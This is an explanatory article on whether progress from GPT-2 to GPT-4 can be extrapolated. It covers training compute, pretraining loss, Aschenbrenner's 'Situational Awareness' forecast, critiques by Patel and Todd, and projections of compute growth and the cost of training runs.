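# Extrapolating from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and beyond: when the assumption of steady progress holds and when it fails

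## The GPT models and the terms used to measure them

GPT is a series of language models from the American company OpenAI. A language model is an artificial intelligence program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. GPT stands for "generative pretrained transformer", and a transformer is the type of neural network that all the models use. GPT-2, released in 2019, could write a few passable paragraphs, while GPT-4, released in 2023, could pass a bar exam. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the growth behind this change would produce a second jump of the same size by the end of 2027. Whether that happens depends on what has been growing, which researchers track mainly by measuring the computation that goes into a model and the error that remains in its predictions.

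### How a model comes about

Before a GPT model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives an average of about 0.7 English words per token. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The vocabulary held about 50,000 tokens in the early versions. To write, the program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

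The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network that turn the incoming tokens into those probabilities. They start out random. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the network predicts the next token of a passage. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that makes that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

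GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in this way. Filtered web pages made up 60% of the mix, and the rest came from pages that Reddit users had recommended, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues drew more heavily, relative to size, on the sources they judged better, so the training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web pages.

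A freshly pretrained model only continues text. If asked a question, it may reply with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is everything done afterwards to make the model useful. For GPT-4 this meant reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate sample answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This changed how the model responded more than it changed the model's knowledge. OpenAI found in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the versions before and after this step did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions.

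The machine-learning author Raschka (2026) similarly writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training gives it access to that knowledge. He adds that most of the attention in 2025 and 2026 went to a newer form of post-training, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, for "floating-point operation", one addition or multiplication. For models of the GPT type there is a simple rule of thumb, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived:

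C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting. For each token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, so four more. Brown and colleagues did the sum for GPT-3, whose "175 billion" parameters are 174.6 billion before rounding:

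6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

A machine performing a million billion operations every second would need about ten years to get through that.

The rule is approximate. It leaves out the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to one another, but this was typically less than a tenth of the total in the models that Brown and colleagues compared. N should also count only the parameters that take part in processing each token, so they halved the count for T5, a Google model that uses half of its parameters on any one token. Applying the rule also requires N and D. OpenAI published neither for GPT-4, so figures for that model's compute are estimates from outside the company.

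Because these quantities grow by multiplication, people in the field count them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so a 100-fold increase is two OOMs and a 100,000-fold increase is five. A threefold increase is about half an OOM, since tripling twice gives roughly a factor of ten. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, a little over two OOMs.

### Pretraining loss

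Pretraining loss is the average error of a model's predictions on text that it did not see in training. Lower is better. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.2 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like" (the probabilities are invented). The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which gives 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91. The loss is the average of these errors, 2.84.

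L = −(ln 0.05 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.02) / 3 ≈ 2.84

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, while one that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8. If more training doubled the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04, the loss on this sentence would fall from 2.84 to 2.61. Real measurements use the same arithmetic on a large body of text.

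The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 17, which means that the model's uncertainty was on average equal to that of a choice among 17 equally likely tokens. Brown and colleagues reported a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3 on the Penn Tree Bank, an old standard collection of text, compared with 35.8 for GPT-2.

Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way. OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss on internal code because none of it was in the training data. In November 2026, it released a chart of losses from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Raschka points out that such a chart shows how well models predict the next token, not how often they solve a task, though he finds it striking how closely the two have moved together.

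### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI at first released only a smaller version, citing worries about misuse. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and answer questions about a passage without any training for that task. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues reported that it scored 55 out of 100 on one such test. That matched or beat three of the four systems they compared it with, all of which had been trained on the test's 127,000 or more training examples. GPT-2 did badly on factual questions. Brown and colleagues cite a score of 4% on Natural Questions, a set of queries that people had typed into Google. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay, Aschenbrenner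 recalls that GPT-2 could barely count to five without a mistake, and that its summaries of articles were hardly better than three sentences picked at random. Some of the samples that impressed people at the time were the best of ten tries.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with almost the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times the size. It surprised people by how much it could pick up from the prompt. A user could type a few worked examples of a task, and GPT-3 would often continue the pattern with no change to its parameters. Given such examples, it added two-digit numbers without error, but it got three-digit sums right 80% of the time and five-digit sums about 10% of the time. Brown and colleagues also asked about 80 Americans to tell its short news articles from human ones. The participants were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

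GPT-3 spelled words backwards correctly less than 1% of the time, perhaps because it works on tokens rather than separate letters. It also had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, and it tended to lose coherence or contradict itself over long passages.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it stopped disclosing model size, data and training compute, citing competition and safety. The model accepted images as well as text. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, against 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Its most famous result was on a simulated bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers, where OpenAI placed it around the top 10% of test takers. That ranking was too high because the comparison group came from a February sitting, when many candidates are repeating an exam they failed in July. *A Llama walks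 into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a recalculation by Martinez that puts GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 62nd percentile of first-time test takers. GPT-4 still scored well above GPT-3.5, with 298 points out of 400 against 213.

GPT-4 did poorly on some programming and mathematics tests. Its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was in the bottom 5%. It solved 3 of 45 hard problems on LeetCode, another programming site. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for high-school students, it scored 30 points out of 150, fewer than GPT-3.5. It also still made up facts, which researchers call hallucination.

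### The later models

OpenAI has since released models much more often, and under less regular names. The dates below for o3 and several of the GPT-5 versions come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of AI models. Two more come from the programmer Simon Willison, who places GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and discussed GPT-6.2 Astra as a new release on November 17, 2026 (Willison, 2026). The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

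| Model | Date | Description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Handles text, images and sound |
| o1 | September 2024 (preview) | Writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | A larger pretrained model, without o1's reasoning stage |
| o3 | April 2025 | Successor to o1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Quick answers and long reasoning under one name |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Update |
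| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Update |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Version for programming |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Update |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before September 2026 | The model with which OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | First model with the number 6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Replacement for GPT-6 Astra |

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are product names, and OpenAI can attach a new number to whatever it likes. GPT-3 was a hundred times larger than GPT-2, with little else changed. The increase in size from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is not public, and o1 has no GPT number. A single name can also refer to more than one model. "GPT-3" at first covered eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and according to the notes to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differs slightly from the one the company offers elsewhere.

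OpenAI could not easily have scaled up each GPT generation by a fixed ratio. Making each model a hundred times larger than the last, every two years, would require a tenfold increase in computing capacity each year, which an expert cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* considers unrealistic. "One GPT generation" is therefore a loose unit of measurement, and a claim about progress from GPT-4 to GPT-6 can be checked only if it includes a figure for compute, loss or test results.

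The two milestones in Aschenbrenner's forecast, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, are defined even more loosely, and neither has an agreed test. Aschenbrenner uses AGI to mean a system that can do all the work of an AI researcher or another professional who works remotely. Other writers set different thresholds, and some also require physical skills. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

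### The early scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis, a belief that dates from about 2020, is that a network of the same kind keeps getting better as its size, data and compute grow, without new ideas. Kaplan and colleagues had found that loss fell smoothly as all three grew, and GPT-3 extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude of compute. At a workshop held after GPT-3's release, several participants expected still larger models to continue the trend, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Brown and colleagues, however, thought that scaling up pure prediction would probably run into limits. The remedies they proposed included learning from human judgments and adding images, and OpenAI used both in GPT-4.

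## The argument: a second jump as large as GPT-2 to GPT-4

Aschenbrenner published his 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, on June 4, 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, until the company fired him that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Aschenbrenner says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and OpenAI treated this as a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, so he had a financial stake in the subject. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner shows enough of his reasoning for readers to check it.

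Aschenbrenner's central claim is that by 2027 models will plausibly be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Accepting this, he writes, "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

### The premises

The graph shows effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If a company uses ten times as many operations, and better methods make each operation do as much as ten did before, effective compute rises 100-fold, or two orders of magnitude (OOMs).

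1. Training compute for the leading models grows by about 0.5 OOM a year, which is roughly a tripling.
2. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a given level of performance requires, also improves by about 0.5 OOM a year.
3. "Unhobbling" adds more. This is Aschenbrenner's word for changes that let a model use ability it already has, such as giving it tools or room to write out its reasoning.
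4. Models get reliably better with each OOM of effective compute.
5. Between 2019 and 2023, these gains took models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4).
6. A jump of the same size will follow by the end of 2027, and from a smart high-school student such a jump plausibly reaches AGI.

The steady-progress assumption is that effective compute keeps growing at its past rate and that each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of ability. Superintelligence is a later step in the argument. In his summary of the essay, Aschenbrenner suggests that hundreds of millions of AGI systems could do a decade's worth of algorithmic research within a year.

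He takes the compute rate from Epoch AI, whose estimates cover about fifteen years of leading systems. Most of the growth in compute came from spending. Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in computer chips, would have added only 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade. The best data on efficiency come from ImageNet, an image-recognition test, where the compute needed for a fixed accuracy fell by about 0.5 OOM a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars.

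The leading companies had stopped publishing their methods by 2024, so Aschenbrenner also tried to infer efficiency from prices. OpenAI charged about the same for GPT-4 at launch as it had for GPT-3. The usual recipe splits any increase in compute, measured in OOMs, equally between a larger model and more data. Four OOMs of extra effective compute should therefore make a model two OOMs larger and about 100 times as expensive to run. If the price stays flat, better algorithms must have offset those two OOMs, half of the total. He calls this calculation naive, since a company can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

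His evidence for reliable returns is largely that pessimistic predictions have been wrong. When researchers released MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of them, and the researchers doubted that larger models alone would get far. A year later the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was over 90%. These results count against people who expected progress to stall, but they are weaker evidence that each OOM produces the same improvement, because scale was not the only thing that changed. Google's Minerva reached 50% by answering each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer.

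Aschenbrenner would class that trick as unhobbling, which he leaves out of his totals because he has no good way to convert it into OOMs, though he thinks the gains are similar in size to the ones he counts. Epoch AI had estimated that tools and similar additions typically improved results on many benchmarks as much as 5 to 30 times more compute would. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, found that GPT-4's success rate on its tasks rose from 5% for the raw model to 20% for the released version, and to nearly 40% with later training and better supporting software.

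Aschenbrenner expected the largest gain to come from test-time compute, the compute a model uses while working on a question. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, which he compares to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months, and would take about four more OOMs of test-time compute. Jones had found that in the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of test-time compute could replace one OOM of training compute. At that ratio, four OOMs would replace about 3.3 OOMs of training compute, which Aschenbrenner rounds to three and likens to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A board game is a weak basis for a claim about language models, and he states the claim conditionally. Still, three months after he published, OpenAI previewed o1, which reasons at length before answering.

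### Redoing the sums

For the earlier jump, Aschenbrenner uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute: about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. He gives the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs, although the lowest figure for GPT-4 is only 2,000 times the figure for GPT-2, or 3.3 OOMs.

He then adds 1 to 2 OOMs for efficiency. The upper figure assumes four years of gains at 0.5 OOM a year. The lower figure assumes two, because GPT-3 was little more than an enlarged GPT-2 and GPT-4 finished pretraining in 2022, so perhaps only two years' worth of better methods went into the jump.

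| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs (best guess 2) |
| Total effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs (best guess 5) |
| Unhobbling, not in the total | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

Both totals are correct as additions, but the best guess of five is on the generous side. With two OOMs for efficiency, it needs three for compute, the top of his range. He describes two OOMs of compute by the end of 2027 as "very likely" and three only as plausible. The midpoints of his two ranges add up to 4.5. His yearly rates, over the four years he says he is projecting, give less:

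(0.5 + 0.5) OOMs a year × 4 years = 4 OOMs

That is an increase of 10,000 times, where the essay promises about 100,000.

Using the right dates removes most of the difference. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than four years and nine months before the end of 2027. At one OOM a year, progress over that period would total 4.8 OOMs, or about 60,000 times. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner counts from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. This would bring the total to 5.3, but a model released in December 2027 will also have finished training earlier, and if the delay is seven months, as it was for GPT-4, the total is again 4.8. The chapter also projects that the largest computing clusters will reach three OOMs above GPT-4's in about 2028, slightly after his deadline.

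Another problem is that the first jump was faster than the trend. It covered 4.5 to 6 OOMs in four years, or 1.1 to 1.5 OOMs a year. Aschenbrenner calls the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 unusual, because OpenAI went from a fairly small experiment to filling a whole data center, and no company can do that twice. At the trend rate of one OOM a year, a second jump of the same size would take 4.5 to 6 years. Counting from GPT-4's release, it would finish between September 2027 and March 2029. A second jump by the end of 2027 is therefore possible on his figures, but that date is early in the range, and the lower half of his estimate of 3 to 6 OOMs would be too small to count as a second jump.

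These corrections shift the date by about a year, and new data could reverse that shift. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, which used later figures, found that a data center of the size expected around 2028 could train a model roughly one order of magnitude larger than Aschenbrenner estimated.

### The exceptions he allows

Aschenbrenner devotes a section to the data wall, the point at which a shortage of useful human-written text slows pretraining. Leading models already trained on much of the public web, and repeating the same text helps only up to a point. Without a new method, he writes, "we'd plateau". A company could still add all five orders of magnitude he counts, but each would improve the model less than before.

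He guesses that the companies will find a way around the problem, for example by having models generate their own training text or practice on problems until they get them right. He could not cite results, since nobody was publishing them, so he relied on the confidence of people inside the companies, deep learning's record of getting past earlier obstacles, and a comparison with students. A student reads a hard mathematics textbook slowly, tries the exercises and discusses them with friends, while a model in pretraining skims it once. He thinks a model that studied more like the student could learn much more from the same pages.

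He also says that the error bars are large. Unhobbling might stop at expert chatbots that never become useful coworkers, or the long trends might break. Progress could also outpace the trends if a small change to training let models reason for much longer. These are substantial concessions for someone who declares that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", and readers who remember only that claim will think he is more certain than he is.

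### "This decade or bust"

In an addendum, Aschenbrenner explains why he stopped spreading his expectations for AGI evenly over the coming decades. People do not know how much effective compute AGI requires, he argues, so they should spread their uncertainty over OOMs instead of years. The chance of reaching AGI in a given year then depends on how many OOMs that year adds:

chance in a year ≈ chance per OOM × OOMs added that year

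Suppose AGI needs up to 15 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, with every figure in that range equally likely. If effective compute grows by one OOM a year, the chance of reaching AGI is about 7% a year. If growth slows to a quarter of an OOM a year, the chance drops below 2%. Aschenbrenner expects more than ten OOMs over the 2020s and then "a slow slog", so most of the near-term probability falls before the early 2030s. If AGI has not arrived by then, it may be a long way off.

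He expects the slowdown because the present growth comes from gains that companies can make only once. Spending on a single cluster can rise from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, but after that it can grow little faster than the economy. Chip designers have already moved from general-purpose processors to chips specialized for AI, and to faster, less precise arithmetic. Algorithmic research has drawn a growing share of the available talent, and that share is also limited. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may rapidly increase their share of the world's AI chips for a few years, but that further scaling would then require an economic transformation.

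The addendum therefore limits the steady-progress assumption to about a decade. It also assumes that reaching AGI depends on adding OOMs. Forecasters still make this assumption. For example, the AI Futures Model, described in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), sets a level of effective compute at which AI could take over a leading company's programming. If AGI instead requires an idea that more compute does not bring any closer, it is no more likely to arrive in a year with many OOMs than in any other year.

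### Patel's and Todd's versions

Six months before Aschenbrenner's essay, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel staged the same dispute as a conversation between a Believer and a Skeptic in *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023). The Believer points out that benchmark performance had improved consistently over eight orders of magnitude, and sees no reason why the next eight should differ. The Believer adds that scaling up GPT-4 another 10,000-fold would cost less than 1% of world GDP, and asks why a hard limit should lie exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning when models had already passed so many supposed limits.

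In reply, the Skeptic estimates that a model that can reliably write a scientific paper would need about 10³⁵ FLOP, nine OOMs more than the largest models of the time. If half of those OOMs have to come from data, companies need close to five OOMs (about 100,000 times) more text than they have. The Skeptic adds that popular benchmarks mostly test memory. GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the problems on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software.

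That last piece of evidence was weakened about a year later, when OpenAI's o3 reportedly solved over 70% of the problems in a checked version of SWE-bench. The estimate of the distance is harder to dismiss. At Aschenbrenner's own rate of one OOM a year, nine OOMs from the end of 2023 would take until the end of 2032, or longer if growth slows, so someone can accept all his growth rates and still reject his date.

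Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. He had adopted the "this decade or bust" argument in a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, but he worried most that models do not learn on the job. A human editor learns an employer's preferences over six months, while a model loses what it has learned when the session ends. He saw no obvious way to fix this and gave even odds that a model would learn as well as a human employee by 2032, which is after he expects growth in compute to slow.

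Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, set out to write something "more balanced than Situational Awareness". *The case for AGI by 2030* (Todd, 2025) puts growth in training compute at fourfold a year and growth in efficiency at threefold, for a combined 12-fold, or 1.1 OOMs, a year. Over five years, that compounds to about 250,000-fold. Todd gives the figure as 300,000 and uses it for both 2019–2023 and 2024–2028. His growth rate is slightly higher than Aschenbrenner's, and his periods are a year longer.

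Todd wrote after o1 and o3, so he could treat reasoning as something that already worked. He relies less on larger pretrained models, and counts reasoning, longer thinking time and software for agents as separate sources of progress. He extrapolates benchmark scores and the length of task an agent can finish, instead of comparing models to schoolchildren. That length had reached almost an hour, and would reach several weeks by 2028 if the trend continued.

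Todd takes most seriously the objection that models may become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at long, vague ones. For example, nobody can quickly check whether a business strategy was good, so there is little to train on. He replies that the length of tasks models can complete has kept growing, and that people can usually break a long task into short ones. He thinks the odds of transformative AI by around 2030 are roughly even, though his estimate varies between 30% and 80% "depending on the day".

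Otherwise he expects a marked slowdown. If compute and efficiency grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, he writes, AI companies would need more than 14 years, not 2.5, to repeat the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The 14-year figure holds if 50% is the combined growth rate. If each grows by 50%, the wait is closer to seven years.

### What a steady extrapolation needs

Aschenbrenner's forecast reduces to two lines of arithmetic, in which *k* is the ability that one OOM adds:

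OOMs gained = OOMs per year × years

ability gained = *k* × OOMs gained

Compute and efficiency both have to keep growing at the same yearly rate. If that rate halved, five orders of magnitude would take ten years instead of five. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expresses little confidence in extrapolating even four years ahead, both because growth in compute will probably begin to slow around the end of that period and because progress might speed up.

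*k* also has to stay constant. Aschenbrenner's statement that models "predictably, reliably get better" with each OOM is weaker than his conclusion requires, because models could improve with every OOM but by less each time. A second 100,000-fold increase would then add less than the first.

The measure of ability also has to be relevant to the forecast. Aschenbrenner wants to know when a model can do a researcher's job, but his evidence is mostly exam scores and comparisons with schoolchildren. A straight line in exam scores would not help if the job depends on something exams don't test, such as Patel's example of learning on the job.

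Finally, there has to be enough data to establish a trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 provide only three points, and any two points fix a straight line, so only one is left to test it. Training compute also did not grow at a steady rate across the three models. It rose by about 1.9 OOMs in the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, then by 1.4 to 2.1 OOMs in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Aschenbrenner can reply that his growth rates come from many more models, and that the link between compute and prediction error has held over about 15 OOMs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also counts compute trends and scaling laws among the inputs with real predictive value, but warns that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against.

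That reply works for compute and for prediction error. The step from those to "smart high-school student" still depends on Aschenbrenner's own grading of three models. He also compared a raw GPT-2 with a GPT-4 that had been through post-training, so part of the difference he saw came from unhobbling. A second jump of the same size would need a similar gain from unhobbling.

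## Training compute: its growth so far and its physical limits

Aschenbrenner's forecast requires training compute to grow another 100- to 1,000-fold (two to three orders of magnitude, or OOMs) between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. Companies can achieve this only if they find electricity, chips and money fast enough and if ever larger numbers of chips can still work together on one model.

### Estimates for the GPT models

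Outside researchers have to estimate the compute of GPT-4 and its successors. The more reliable method starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilization

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because the chips spend much of a run waiting for data. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an online forum, puts GPT-4's training hardware at about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 0.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Outsiders usually suggest that the run lasted 100 days, in which time those chips could have performed at most 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which would mean a utilization of about a third.

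When the hardware details are missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models with published figures, then finds the compute that matches this model's score. In a test on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The two methods give different estimates for GPT-4.5. Its benchmark scores imply 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's figure. But Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI ran 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B imply a utilization of about 38% on the same type of chip. At that rate, the middle of Epoch AI's ranges gives about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 12 times GPT-4's figure. The hardware estimate is more believable, because an estimate based on benchmark scores will be too low if the model turns compute into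 scores inefficiently.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | About 80 times (1.9 OOMs) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | About 70 times (1.8 OOMs) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ from scores, 2.5 × 10²⁶ from hardware | 3 or 12 times (0.5 or 1.1 OOMs) |
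| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No figure, but probably less than GPT-4.5 | A decrease |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Only a prediction: more than GPT-4.5 | Unknown |

Even the figure for GPT-2 is uncertain. Transformer equates 10²⁷ FLOP with a million GPT-2 training runs, which implies 10²¹ FLOP per run, a quarter of the number in the table.

### From spare hardware to new buildings

Training compute grew about 33-fold a year from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Growth then slowed to 4.4-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and, by the hardware estimate, to 3.7-fold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

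Aschenbrenner noted that OpenAI could move that fast only once, because GPT-2 was so small. A single H100, at Llama's utilization, could train GPT-2 in about four months. OpenAI could then train GPT-3 without waiting for anyone to build a new kind of data center. But GPT-4.5 needed more compute than OpenAI's largest cluster had. The technical notes *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the compute "was not available as part of one cluster", so his team spread the run over several.

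Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that training runs can grow faster than the world's total computing power only by using a larger share of it, and that share cannot grow forever.

GPT-5 broke the pattern for a different reason. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in compute to post-training. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. New methods of reasoning training then made extra post-training unusually worthwhile. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a company cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training would match one that cost $200 million to pretrain.

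OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5. But experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, and OpenAI would have needed more high-quality post-training data than it had. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore chose a smaller model it could finish sooner.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. It cited an estimate that companies can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would catch up after eight months, and further growth would then increase total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute to train than GPT-4.5.

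The decrease also applies only to the final training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for all research and development, including experiments, in 2024, and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025.

### The growth rate and its parts

Aschenbrenner's growth rate for training compute, 0.5 OOM (3.2-fold) a year, was lower than the published estimates. In June 2024, when his essay was published, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put growth at four to five times a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, puts it at fivefold, or 0.7 OOM, a year for leading language models since 2020. From GPT-4's release to the end of 2027, training compute would grow by 2.4 OOMs at Aschenbrenner's rate and by 3.3 OOMs at Epoch AI's rate of 0.7 OOM a year.

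The faster trend describes the largest models, which are not always the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI. That is growth of at most 0.2 OOM a year. Extrapolating the ability of the best models from the training compute of the largest therefore mixes two different trends.

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run in mid-2026 was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI that used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was 24 times GPT-4's compute, which put Grok 4 slightly ahead of Aschenbrenner's trend line when it came out. The absence of a larger known run since then is weak evidence of a slowdown, because someone may have trained a larger model without publishing the figures.

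One way to split the growth in training compute is by its physical components. Epoch AI found that since 2018 the number of chips in a leading training run had grown 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold.

1.69 × 1.41 × 1.53 ≈ 3.6

A direct estimate of total growth over the same period is 4.2-fold. Combining the growth in chip count, run length and chip speed gives a slightly lower figure because the records for many models lack at least one of the three. By these estimates, about 40% of the growth came from adding chips, a third from longer runs and the rest from faster chips.

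The other way to split the growth in compute is into spending and performance per dollar. The cost of a leading training run has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the overall trend. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses 2.5-fold yearly growth in investment and 1.5-fold yearly improvement in hardware, for a total of about fourfold. In both estimates, spending contributes more than hardware.

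Run length will probably stop growing before the other two. A long run commits a company to the chips and methods it had at the start, while competitors who start later can use better ones. Suppose that a company has a fixed release date and that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*. A run that lasts *T* years then achieves an amount of useful work proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, this gives:

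T = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI gives the same 8.6 months and expects leading runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Since 2020, longer runs have multiplied training compute by 1.4 a year. Without that contribution, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, or by 0.55 OOM. Aschenbrenner's assumption may therefore fit the years after 2027 better than the years he drew it from.

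### When would one run cost $1 trillion?

Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. If spending on the largest run triples every year from there, the time until a run costs $1 trillion is:

years = ln(10¹² / (5 × 10⁸)) / ln 3 = ln 2,000 / ln 3 ≈ 6.9

Counting from mid-2025, a training run would reach a trillion dollars in the middle of 2032. At the measured growth rate of 3.5-fold a year, it would happen about a year earlier, and if spending only doubled each year, it would happen in 2036. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, the trillion-dollar run of 2032 would use about 30,000 times Grok 4's compute, or 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

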